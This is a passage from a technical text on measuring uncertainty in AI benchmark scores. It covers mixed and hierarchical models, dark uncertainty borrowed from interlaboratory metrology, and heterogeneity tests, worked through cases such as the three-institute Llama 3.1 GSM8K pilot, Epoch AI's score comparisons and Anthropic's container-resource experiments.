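Keller and colleagues tested GLMMs on simulated data and on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (an exam in several languages). For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's estimates were close to plain averages, but its confidence intervals were narrower. The usual formula gave the widest intervals, and averages that used repeated answers gave intervals in between.

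The GLMM gains its extra precision from assumptions. The usual form assumes that item difficulties follow a normal distribution, that items are independent draws and that effects add up on the log-odds scale. If a benchmark consists mostly of trivial and impossible items, the first assumption is wrong and the interval may be too narrow. NIST limits its claim about precision to GLMMs that are "well specified", and notes that a fitted GLMM provides some ways to check the assumptions.

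The estimated difficulties can also show where item variance comes from. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 AI models than physics or biology questions, so an evaluator could add subject to her error model and attribute some of the item variance to it. The question writers' own difficulty ratings would help much less, because they were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the ratings may be inaccurate even for people.

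Variance shares from a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) are not comparable with shares from a linear model. In the April version of his preprint, Messing refitted a set of safety verdicts, 94% of them "safe", on the log-odds scale, and the largest component's share rose from 44% to 87% with no change in the data. Near 0% or 100%, a large change in log-odds corresponds to a small change in the score. He keeps the linear model for projections because the formula for SE² requires variances that add up on the scale of the score.

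### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Evaluations of agents often produce too few results for each task or benchmark to give stable estimates on their own. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases. The framework arranges results in levels, with runs grouped by item, items by benchmark, and benchmarks by domain, such as coding. Each level has its own variance, and the evaluator states in advance, as a prior distribution, which values she considers plausible.

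The levels share information through partial pooling, which draws each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups. In the simplest case, the group's own data get the weight

τ²/(τ² + σ²/n),

where τ² is the variance between groups, σ² the variance of a single result and n the number of results in the group. Suppose an AI model averages 70% across a family of benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them, and scores 90% on a new one. If the new benchmark has ten items, its own score gets a weight of about 0.11 and the pooled estimate is 72%. With 1,000 items the weight is 0.92 and the estimate is 88%. Pooling reduces the influence of lucky scores on small samples, but it would also hide a real 90% on a ten-item benchmark unlike the others.

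Luettgau and colleagues recommend several checks on the statistical model. Before fitting it, the evaluator simulates scores from the priors to see whether those scores look sensible. The software then draws four separate chains of random samples of the parameter values, and the chains should agree. Afterwards, the evaluator can simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real results. To choose between statistical models, she can use the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well each would predict new data and penalises unnecessary flexibility.

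Luettgau and colleagues' first example has 1,257 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding and 6,768 on reasoning. Their hierarchical model estimated accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and put overall performance midway between the two. The plain average over all the answers is higher, at 78%, because most of them came from reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues call this average an overestimate, but the two overall figures estimate different quantities, since the plain average weights every answer equally and the hierarchical model's figure weights every domain equally.

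The example also shows how much a prior can affect the estimated standard deviation between domains. The prior for this standard deviation puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two domains differ by 1.8. The prior hardly affects the estimates of 47% and 84% for the domains themselves, because each domain has thousands of answers. But it pulls the estimated standard deviation far below what the data suggest, because two domains provide so little information about how much domains vary in general.

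A second example compared the same AI model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The hierarchical model gave much the same differences as ordinary t-tests. The benchmarks had between 257 and 3,498 items each, and pooling adds little with samples of that size.

The third example, on the agent benchmark GAIA, bears most directly on unexplained variance. Four AI models attempted 165 tasks, with ten repeats per task, at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11,650 results. On most tasks the models succeeded every time or failed every time. A binomial model, which gives every attempt in a group the same chance of success, predicts far fewer such extremes. Luettgau and colleagues got a better fit from a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance itself vary around its predicted value p. The number of successes in n attempts then has variance

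n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)/(φ + 1)],

where a smaller φ means more variation. With ten attempts and p = 0.5, the binomial standard deviation is 1.6 successes. If φ is 1, it rises to 3.7.

The extra variation is what remains after the statistical model has accounted for the AI system, the task, its difficulty and the reasoning effort. It includes cases where one AI system does unexpectedly well or badly on one task. The parameter φ measures how large this variation is but not what causes it, so an evaluator who reports variance components should list this variation as unexplained.

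Luettgau and colleagues also conclude from WAIC that reasoning effort improves performance, because the beta-binomial model with reasoning effort beat a binomial model without it. But the two models also differ in their distribution, so a beta-binomial model without reasoning effort would have been a cleaner comparison. The estimated effects of reasoning effort are better evidence. They were clearly positive for OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty and for o1 on easy and medium tasks, but not for o1 on hard tasks.

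### What stays in the residual, and what never reaches it

The residual contains every effect that varied during the pilot but has no term of its own. In the reduced model above, it includes three-way interactions, such as a judge being harsh on one item under one prompt. These may be small, since each of the three-way interactions Messing tested in safety data made up less than 2% of the variance. He also lists variation from the reasoning text that some AI models write before they answer, which his framework does not separate from other variation between runs. The framework also has no term for a judge who favours a particular AI model.

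Without repeated runs, the residual also mixes run variation with the highest-order interaction, and the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter advises reporting the two as a single term. Repeated runs separate them only if each run produces a new response. When Anand first collected three judgments for every combination, the service between his software and the judges returned a saved copy of an earlier response in 99.8% of the repeated cases. The run variance was therefore zero, and the judges appeared perfectly consistent. He noticed the copies because he had logged an identifier for every response.

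Adding terms doesn't always improve the analysis. An extra interaction can remove a bias, but the evaluator must also estimate its variance from the same data. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter suggests asking whether a term changes the conclusion, such as the ranking or the reliability, and whether it improves predictions of held-back results. An interaction with no pattern across items can't help predict results for a combination that nobody has tried, so held-back results can test it only if they are further runs of combinations already in the data.

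Two factors may also have varied together. If one judge did all her marking before the provider updated the AI model and another did all hers afterwards, the analysis counts the effect of the update as variance between judges. This error does not increase the residual.

A factor that stayed constant throughout the pilot adds nothing to the residual. A pilot with one harness has no harness component, so the projection formula treats harness variance as zero. The residual can be tiny even when the missing component is larger than all the others. Messing's example is a toxicity benchmark that contains no coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete estimates. The size of such an effect can be measured only by running another pilot in which the factor varies.

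### Estimating a variance from a few judges or prompts

Even when a factor did vary, its variance component may be poorly estimated. A judge variance estimated from three or four judges is about as imprecise as a run variance estimated from three or four overall scores, however many items the judges mark. In the invented pilot, the estimated standard deviation between the four judges was 3 points. If judges' averages follow a normal distribution, the data are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1.1 to 12.5 points. The projected standard error for 1,000 items and one judge, given above as 3.3 points, could then be anywhere from 1.8 to 12.6 points.

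The estimate can also miss the effect completely. If the true standard deviation is 3 points, about one such pilot in nine will show no more variance between the four judges than random variation in marks alone would produce. The subtraction then gives zero or a negative number, which software commonly reports as zero, so a reader would think that varying the judges had no effect.

For the same 800 marks, the evaluator could have used ten judges on 80 items each. An estimate of 3 points would then be compatible with true values from about 1.0 to 6.7, which nearly halves the upper limit. Adding prompts is easy because writing ten of them takes little work. Judges are harder to add because models from one developer are not independent draws. After adjusting for how each judge used the scale, Anand found that in a panel of openly available models, judges from different model families disagreed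 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

The choice of judges can matter as much as their number. From his MT-Bench results, Anand calculated the highest reliability that a single judge could reach with unlimited items,

σ²(system)/(σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)).

With nine judges, the limit was 0.600. He then left out a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate he had accessed through a different provider, and the limit rose to 0.798. The judges' disagreement about particular systems fell from 67% of the true variance between systems to 25%. Both limits come from the same data and formula, so neither means much without a list of the judges.

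An evaluator who has only three judges and no way to get more can treat them as fixed. She then reports each judge's score and the average of the three, and makes no claim about what score a fourth judge would have given.

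## How can evaluators tell that their error bars are too small?

An evaluator's own pilot cannot measure the error from a harness, answer parser or hosting service that she never changes. Laboratories that measure physical quantities have the same problem, so several of them measure the same thing and compare results. If the results are much further apart than expected from the stated uncertainties, either some of those uncertainties are too small or the laboratories were measuring different quantities.

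### Lead in tuna

The Analytical Methods Committee (2012), in *Dark uncertainty*, describes an exercise in which laboratories measured the lead in a sample of tuna. Each reported a concentration and an uncertainty. If the uncertainties had been right, the results would have had a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million. The observed figure was 0.122, even though the committee used a robust calculation that discounts outliers. Because variances add, the missing part was

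√(0.122² − 0.031²) = 0.118 parts per million.

The laboratories' own accounts of their errors therefore explained only about 6% of the variance in their results.

Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, found that the uncertainties laboratories calculated for a range of chemical methods were generally much smaller than the standard deviations between laboratories using the same methods. This was true both in routine analysis and in key comparisons, the international exercises in which national measurement institutes check their results against each other. Toman and Possolo (2009), in *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons*, also report that laboratories' results in such exercises often differ by much more than their stated uncertainties.

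The committee calls the number of available studies modest. Its paper and Thompson and Ellison's are not independent evidence, because Thompson and Ellison drafted both. In a separate case from physics, Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019) collected 16 measurements of G, the constant that sets the strength of gravity, in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*. The standard deviation of the 16 values was 4.2 times the median stated uncertainty.

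Physicists have since found some of the errors. In 1999 one group published a value of 6.6699 for the gravitational constant (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²), with an uncertainty of 0.0007. In 2005 it raised the value to 6.6723, after allowing for the air that its heavy masses displaced and for uneven density inside them. The correction was more than three times the original uncertainty.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

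Repeatability is the agreement between repeated measurements by one laboratory under unchanged conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement between laboratories that each use their own set-up. If s_r is the standard deviation of one laboratory's repeated results and s_L is the standard deviation of the laboratories' own constant offsets, the reproducibility standard deviation s_R follows from

s_R² = s_r² + s_L².

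A laboratory's offset stays the same when it repeats a test, so the standard deviation between laboratories, s_L, does not show up in its own data. *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment* (2024) separates the variance within laboratories from the variance between them and treats the variance between them as the dark uncertainty.

Even with only repeated runs, an evaluator can check whether her scores vary more than her error model allows. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the spread comes from the judge, which generates new marking criteria for the tasks in every run. If random errors on different tasks were independent, the true standard deviation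 between runs could be at most √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points, and would be that high only if every task had the same chance of success. The observed 5.4 points is weak evidence that something shifts the scores of whole runs, because even if every task did have the same chance of success, chance would produce a figure this high about 15% of the time.

Good repeatability is much less informative. In food analysis, according to the Analytical Methods Committee, the reproducibility standard deviation tends to be about twice the repeatability standard deviation, so the committee treats any stated uncertainty below twice the repeatability figure as suspect. It also cites a 2008 study by Ellison and Mathieson of laboratory proficiency tests. Laboratories that based their stated uncertainty on repeatability were by far the most likely to have errors much larger than that uncertainty.

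### Should the uncertainty come from a budget or from a comparison?

Chemists disagree about how to estimate uncertainty better. Some work from the bottom up, following the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, an international standard from 1993. They list everything that could affect the result, give each source a standard deviation and combine these. Others work from the top down, taking the standard deviation of results across laboratories as the uncertainty without identifying its sources.

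The committee illustrates the weakness of budgets with a test for pesticide in food. The equation for the result contains the weight of the food, the volume of the extract, the concentration of a standard solution and the ratio of two instrument readings. Together these contribute an uncertainty of about 2%. Variation between repeated measurements is larger, and including it brings the total to perhaps 10%. But the equation has no term for pesticide that stays behind in the food or breaks down before it reaches the instrument, and these losses can cause very large errors. They are also hard to measure, so they tend to be missing from the budget.

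Supporters of top-down estimates argue that chemical processes interact in too many ways for anyone to list them all. When laboratories each carry out the method in their own way, they vary the unlisted factors more or less at random, so the spread between their results includes the effects of those factors. Supporters of uncertainty budgets reply that this spread leaves out any bias in the method itself, because every laboratory shares it. Each side says the other's figure is too small, and the committee thinks both are usually right. Ellison and Mathieson found reproducibility standard deviations 1.5 to 2 times as large as the figures from budgets, and even these larger figures omit the method's bias.

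The committee also suspects a psychological cause. Chemists are trained to aim for the smallest possible uncertainty, and customers tend to choose the laboratory that reports the smallest. Many laboratories also estimate their precision on finely ground, well-mixed control samples that are easier to measure than the samples customers send.

In these terms, published error bars on AI benchmarks are bottom-up budgets with one or two entries, and splitting the variance among items, prompts and judges makes the budget longer. A top-down figure would come from independent evaluators testing the same model on the same benchmark, which rarely happens. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered more than 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party.

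When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. That figure does not show how often error bars are too small, because the same threshold is applied to benchmarks of every size. If two independent scores each have a standard error of three points, they will differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time through sampling error alone. On a benchmark with 10,000 items, a gap of two points may be harder to attribute to sampling error.

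### Q, the Birge ratio and τ

A proper test compares the gaps between scores with their standard errors. Suppose k evaluators report scores x₁ to xₖ with standard errors s₁ to sₖ. Each score gets a weight wⱼ = 1/sⱼ², so that precise scores count for more, and x̄ is the weighted mean, Σwⱼxⱼ/Σwⱼ. The statistic for heterogeneity, known as Cochran's Q, is

Q = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)².

Q is the sum of the squared distances between each score and the mean, with each distance measured in that score's standard errors. If the error bars are complete and the errors are independent and roughly normal, Q for k scores follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and averages k − 1. With three evaluators, it averages 2 and exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. For 16 measurements of the gravitational constant G, Merkatas and colleagues obtained a Q of 198, when 15 would be typical.

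The Birge ratio turns Q into a correction factor:

R = √(Q/(k − 1)).

Multiplying every standard error by R brings Q down to its expected value. For G the ratio is 3.6.

A random-effects model adds something to each error bar instead of multiplying it. It treats a score as

xⱼ = μ + λⱼ + εⱼ,

where μ is the value that all the evaluators are trying to measure, εⱼ is the error that evaluator j has allowed for, and λⱼ is an offset due to her set-up. The offsets have a standard deviation of τ, which is the dark uncertainty. They raise the expected value of Q from k − 1 to

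(k − 1) + τ²(Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ²/Σwⱼ).

Setting this equal to the observed Q and solving for τ² gives

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ²/Σwⱼ),

or zero if Q is smaller than k − 1. Statisticians call this the DerSimonian–Laird estimate. When all the standard errors are equal, it reduces to the variance of the scores minus the squared standard error, the same subtraction as for the tuna.

*Bayesian model selection* (2021) reports that physicists and chemists generally prefer the Birge ratio, while medical researchers prefer the random-effects model. In the paper's numerical study, the random-effects model still estimated the overall mean well when the errors followed the Birge model, but the Birge model could be unreliable when the errors followed the random-effects model.

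The random-effects model also suits AI evaluations better than the Birge ratio does. Suppose one evaluator uses 100 items and has a standard error of 4.6 points, while another uses 10,000 items and has a standard error of 0.46 points. A Birge ratio of 2 would add 4.6 points to the first standard error and 0.46 to the second. But the effect of an unusual prompt or a faulty parser doesn't shrink as the number of items grows, so both evaluators need the same allowance for it.

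### Three institutes test Llama 3.1 405B

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (November 2024) reports AI scores in enough detail to apply the test. The network links government bodies that test AI models. In a pilot, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US institute got 96.4% (±0.5), the UK institute 94.8% (±0.6) and the Singapore institute 89.9%.

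The pilot report doesn't define the ± figures or give one for Singapore. For GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the binomial formula gives standard errors of 0.51 points for the US score and 0.61 for the UK score, so the ± figures are almost certainly one standard error. The same formula gives 0.83 for Singapore.

With these standard errors, the weights are 3.80 for the US, 2.68 for the UK and 1.45 for Singapore, and the weighted mean is 94.67%. The US score adds 3.80 × 1.73² = 11.4 to Q, the UK score adds less than 0.1, and the Singapore score adds 1.45 × 4.77² = 33.0. Q is therefore about 44.5. If the error bars were complete, Q would be that high about twice in ten billion trials.

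The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that the differences came from how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and from limits on the number of tokens the model could use for reasoning. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's score | 89.9% | 96.2% |
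| Weighted mean | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Q (2 degrees of freedom) | 44.5 | 4.5 |
| Chance of a Q this large if the error bars are complete | About 2 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Birge ratio | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Estimate of τ | 2.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 95% interval for τ | 1.6 to 21 points | 0 to 5.5 points |

Singapore later calculated that its original score was 6.3 points too low, which is more than seven standard errors. All three institutes had reason to look for a fault because Singapore's score differed from the other two, and they used the logs to find it.

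Statistical pooling would have been a poor substitute for the debugging. Applied to the original scores, the Birge method gives a combined estimate of 94.7% and the random-effects model gives 93.8%, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. Both methods account for the disagreement between the scores, but both estimates include 6.3 points of error that the institutes could remove. The random-effects model also adds 2.9 points of dark uncertainty to every score, although most of the error was in one of them. Merkatas and colleagues object to adding the same amount to every score and propose a model that assigns different amounts of dark uncertainty to different groups of results, but three scores are too few for that to help much.

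Toman and Possolo recommend keeping every laboratory's result, including outliers, and modelling the spread. Excluding results leads to an underestimate of dark uncertainty, according to the filtration comparison. In the pilot, an evaluator who discarded Singapore's 89.9% would have got roughly the right score but learned nothing about parsing.

### How far to trust the corrected scores

The Q of 4.5 understates the excess variance in the corrected scores because it assumes independent errors. All three institutes used the same items, so part of the sampling error cancels when their scores are compared, as it does when two models attempt the same items. The scores should therefore be closer together than their standard errors suggest. A Q of 4.5 passes the usual test, but if half of the error variance is shared, the appropriate value is about 9.0, and complete error bars would produce a Q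 that high only about 1% of the time.

The gap between the US and UK scores shows the effect. The US institute's run missed about 48 of the 1,319 problems, and the UK institute's missed about 69. Suppose the two runs had 24 missed problems in common. Then the US run solved 45 problems that the UK run missed, and the UK run solved 24 that the US run missed. If the two set-ups were equally good, the difference between those counts would have a standard deviation of √(45 + 24), or 8.3. The actual difference of 21 is 2.5 standard deviations. Even if the runs had no missed problems in common, it would be about 2 standard deviations.

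The corrected scores therefore probably still contain a small effect of the set-up, although choosing the widest of three gaps makes that effect look a little more significant than it is. The US and Singapore institutes, whose final scores are 0.2 points apart, used the same eight worked examples in their prompts, and the UK institute did not. The examples may explain the remaining 1.6 points, but nobody can tell from the scores alone.

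Three evaluators also provide little information about τ. Before the debugging, the data were compatible with a dark uncertainty of 1.6 to 21 points. The corrected scores are compatible with both zero and 5.5 points. If three evaluators have equal standard errors and τ is as large as those standard errors, Q will exceed its 5% threshold only 22% of the time. With ten evaluators, it will still do so only about half the time.

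*Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how error bars can pass the Q test and still be too small. Three methods of measuring the width of a line on a computer chip gave 12.9, 13.4 and 12.6 nanometres, with 95% margins of 0.2 to 0.3 nanometres. A random-effects model put the dark uncertainty at 0.5 nanometres, but the Q test stopped detecting a problem once Dixson and colleagues added only a quarter of the corresponding variance to the stated uncertainties. When there are only a few results, they advise assuming that the results are inconsistent unless separate evidence shows that they agree.

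The estimate of τ also depends on the method used. Merkatas and colleagues estimated τ for the 16 measurements of G as 0.00056 with the DerSimonian–Laird method and as 0.00127 with a model in which extreme errors are more likely. An evaluator who reports τ should therefore name the method and give an interval.

### When evaluators differ by choice

The same pilot included SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. It is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The US institute obtained 82.7 (±0.3), Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3 (±0.4). The US and UK scores are almost 19 standard errors apart, a worse disagreement than on GSM8K.

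This time the institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see how much difference they made, so there was no bug to fix. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave detailed instructions and spent extra time improving its prompt on this benchmark. The other two gave basic instructions and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, though Singapore's prompt also included four worked examples.

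Q measures only how far apart the scores are, so it can't be used to distinguish this case from the one on GSM8K. The two cases differ in their estimand, or target. Here, 73.3 is the wrong number if the target is what the model can do with a carefully engineered prompt, and 82.7 is wrong if the target is performance with basic instructions. The average of the three scores doesn't estimate either target. If the target is the average over the prompts that competent evaluators might write, the spread is real uncertainty and should be included in the error bar. The institutes responded by reporting a distribution of scores across prompting strategies.

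Someone reading only the scores would have found 9.4 points of unexplained variance. The notes that the institutes kept on their prompts attach the gap to a set of known differences, but the prompts differed in several ways at once, so separating the effects would need experiments that change one thing at a time. (The network has since held a joint exercise on agents, as UK AISI, the UK institute, reports.)

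### Scores that agree

Independent evaluators sometimes agree. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compared its scores on GPQA Diamond with those that eight AI developers had published, using one model from each. GPT-5, for instance, scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% according to Epoch. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch divided each gap by its own standard error and found that none was statistically significant.

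These eight tests had little power. Epoch's standard errors range from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score had to be 3.9 to 6.3 points away from Epoch's to count as different. With a typical standard error of 2.7, a test would detect a true three-point exaggeration only about one time in five.

The developers' scores and Epoch's agree more closely than Epoch's standard errors imply. If those standard errors described the gaps correctly, the squares of the eight ratios would add up to about 8, but they add up to 3.0. A total that low would occur by chance only about 7% of the time. The likely reason is that the developers and Epoch used the same 198 questions. Epoch runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, so variation between reruns alone would give a standard error of less than one point. Most of Epoch's two to three points must therefore come from the choice of questions, and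 that part cancels when both scores are based on the same questions.

Across the eight models, the published scores average 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 2.0. This average makes a large systematic exaggeration unlikely, which the eight separate tests could not do. Mistral had not published a score for Mistral Large, so the comparison used one from a third party. Without that model, the average gap is 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.1. This is compatible with developers choosing settings that suit their own models slightly better, but the evidence is weak because it depends on excluding one model after seeing the data.

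One model per developer is also a narrow sample. Epoch's benchmarking hub describes a much larger gap for a model outside the comparison, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55% with a standard error of three points. Epoch thinks different settings caused the gap, but says the exact cause is hard to find because published results often omit the prompt and temperature.

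In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch found that the differences were not significant with only 198 questions. The settings may still have an effect, because a benchmark of that size would miss many effects of a few points.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports an experience similar to Epoch's. When IBM researchers reran tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard, most of their scores matched the official records. GSM8K may therefore not be typical of simple question-and-answer benchmarks, especially since the pilot was a first attempt at joint testing and the institutes set out to explore differences in method.

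Agreement is weaker evidence if evaluators have adjusted their set-ups to achieve it. Epoch says that people who test open models through outside hosting services have to experiment a lot to reproduce known scores. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the new name of the network behind the pilot), suggests using other people's published results to validate an evaluation. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but an evaluator who looks for faults only when her score differs from the published one will miss any fault that brings the two closer, and the scores are then no longer independent.

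### Bias that every evaluator shares

A bias that all evaluators share, such as the one from a faulty answer key, adds no spread, so none of these tests can detect it. If b is the shared bias, each score becomes

xⱼ = μ + b + λⱼ + εⱼ,

and the weighted mean also rises by b. Each difference xⱼ − x̄ stays the same, and so do Q, the Birge ratio and τ. Dixson and colleagues therefore describe their estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound. They call an error common to all results unobservable and give it a high priority for investigation.

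Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the questions during training, also affects every evaluator who uses the same benchmark. If eight developers had all trained on GPQA questions, their published scores and Epoch's would still match. Epoch acknowledges that its comparison would not capture systematic biases in its own method.

Evaluators may also share a hosting service. When Epoch tested gpt-oss through different services, one service did not receive the correct setting for how much the model should reason, and the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Several evaluators using that service at the highest level could agree closely on a score that was too low.

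Chemists look for this kind of bias by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and measuring how much of it they recover. An AI evaluator could similarly run answers she knows are right through her parser and judge. If any were marked wrong, she would have found a fault without needing another evaluator. The Analytical Methods Committee warns that a poor recovery reliably shows a problem, but a good one doesn't rule one out, because the added substance may be easier to extract than the original. Answers written for the test may likewise be tidier than a model's, so it would be better to use real transcripts that a person has marked, including long and badly formatted ones.

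## How are the causes of score differences found?

A large Q means that evaluators' scores disagree by more than the error bars allow, but it doesn't explain why. The three institutes that tested Llama 3.1 on GSM8K found out why their scores differed by sharing code and reading transcripts. Evaluators can do this more systematically by matching their set-ups, comparing results item by item, reading the logs for items whose results differ, and then testing each suspected cause with an experiment.

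### From a gap to a cause

The evaluator starts by listing the settings of both tests and removing whatever differences she can. Even a simple benchmark may have many. Epoch AI found four different prompts and three default temperatures across four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond. The two tests may also use different items. OpenAI, for instance, ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If the gap closes once the settings match, its cause is probably among the settings that changed, but the evaluator doesn't yet know which one. If the gap remains, it may come from chance or from something that neither side recorded.

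Next she compares the results item by item. A five-point gap on 100 items could come from five items that only one set-up solves, or from 45 disputed items that split 25 to 20. Some disputes are normal, because two runs of a single set-up also disagree. If the model solves item i with probability pᵢ, two runs should disagree on an average of

Σ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

items. On the invented benchmark used earlier, where a model always solves 60 items, never solves 20 and solves the other 20 half the time, the formula gives 10 items. Two evaluators who find 12 disputed items therefore have little to explain, but 30 would be far too many for chance.

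Repeated runs help an evaluator choose which logs to read. Suppose each set-up attempts every item five times. An item with a 50% success rate under both set-ups will pass all five times under one and fail all five under the other only once in 512 cases. Even a benchmark of 500 such items would produce about one by chance, so if a dozen items show this pattern, their logs are good ones to read. The comparison cannot reveal faults that both set-ups share.

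She looks in the logs for answers that stop abruptly, tool errors, and correct answers that the parser missed. She also needs to read some logs from undisputed items. If answers stop abruptly in nine of ten disputed items but also in 80 of 90 undisputed ones, the cut-offs probably don't explain the gap. Logs can suggest a cause, but they can't show what would have happened without it. An agent that ran out of memory might have given a wrong answer anyway.

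To find the cause of a score difference, the evaluator changes the suspected factor and keeps everything else fixed. She should alternate between the two settings during the test, because a hosted model may change from one day to the next. If she changes several things together, she learns only their combined effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after the test's harness, environments and token limits were upgraded together in February 2026. That is a sensible way to improve a test, but readers can't tell from the scores before and after how much each change contributed.

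Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes that work only in combination. Suppose a model scores 60% with an old harness and a low token limit. Changing only the harness leaves the score at 60% because attempts still end too early, and raising only the limit leaves it there because the old harness doesn't use the extra tokens. Making both changes raises the score to 75%. The evaluator has to run all four combinations to find that the 15-point gain requires both changes.

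Crossing factors in this way takes more data. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of s, the average effect of one factor also has a standard error of s. The interaction is the difference between the harness's effect at the high limit and at the low limit. Its standard error is 2s, so estimating it as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many runs. With more than two or three factors, a pilot that estimates variance components can first show which factors are worth testing in an experiment.

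### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processors

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks failed because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which agents work, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to differences in how Anthropic's system and the leaderboard's system enforced limits on computing resources.

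Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. The software that runs a container has two settings, the amount it reserves and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard's hosting provider let containers briefly exceed the recommended amount.

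Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. It kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount to three times as much | 5.8% to 2.1% | About +2 points |
| Three times as much to no cap | 2.1% to 0.5% | Almost +4 points |
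| Recommended amount to no cap | 5.8% to 0.5% | +6 points |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly stopped containers from crashing. The fall in errors was far too large to be due to chance, but a change in success as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 40% of the time. Anthropic concluded that most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because success rose by about two points while errors fell by 3.7, which would also fit half of the rescued attempts succeeding. The conclusion depends more on what Anthropic saw the agents doing before the containers crashed.

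Above three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points while success rose by almost four. Even if every attempt saved from such an error had succeeded, more than two points of the gain must have come from other attempts. With more memory, agents could install large software packages and run demanding test suites. For example, one task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models first install the usual Python data science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. The limit therefore affects which strategies can succeed, so a test with a tight limit partly measures how sparingly an agent uses memory.

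The overall effect is better established than the threshold. A six-point difference would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Anthropic gives no such figure for the step from three times the recommended amount to no cap, and it identified the threshold after seeing the six results. Other Anthropic models showed an effect in the same direction, though its size varied. Anthropic has not tested other developers' models rigorously.

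The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, as one would expect, since its tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory limits, and success was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it has not measured that effect.

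### Harnesses and model providers

Epoch AI found larger differences between harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. These are the widest gaps among several harnesses, so a typical switch would change the score less. Switching a whole harness also doesn't show which part of it caused the change.

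To test model providers, the companies that run open models on their own servers, Epoch AI kept its GPQA Diamond test the same and changed only the provider. It used several open models and averaged four runs for each combination. Scores differed between providers for every model, and the responses contained several kinds of fault:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived in a short time.
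- Some returned empty or incomplete answers even though the model had not reached its token limit.
- Some cut answers off at a lower limit than the one they advertised.
- A few answers took longer than the ten minutes allowed, and occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens.

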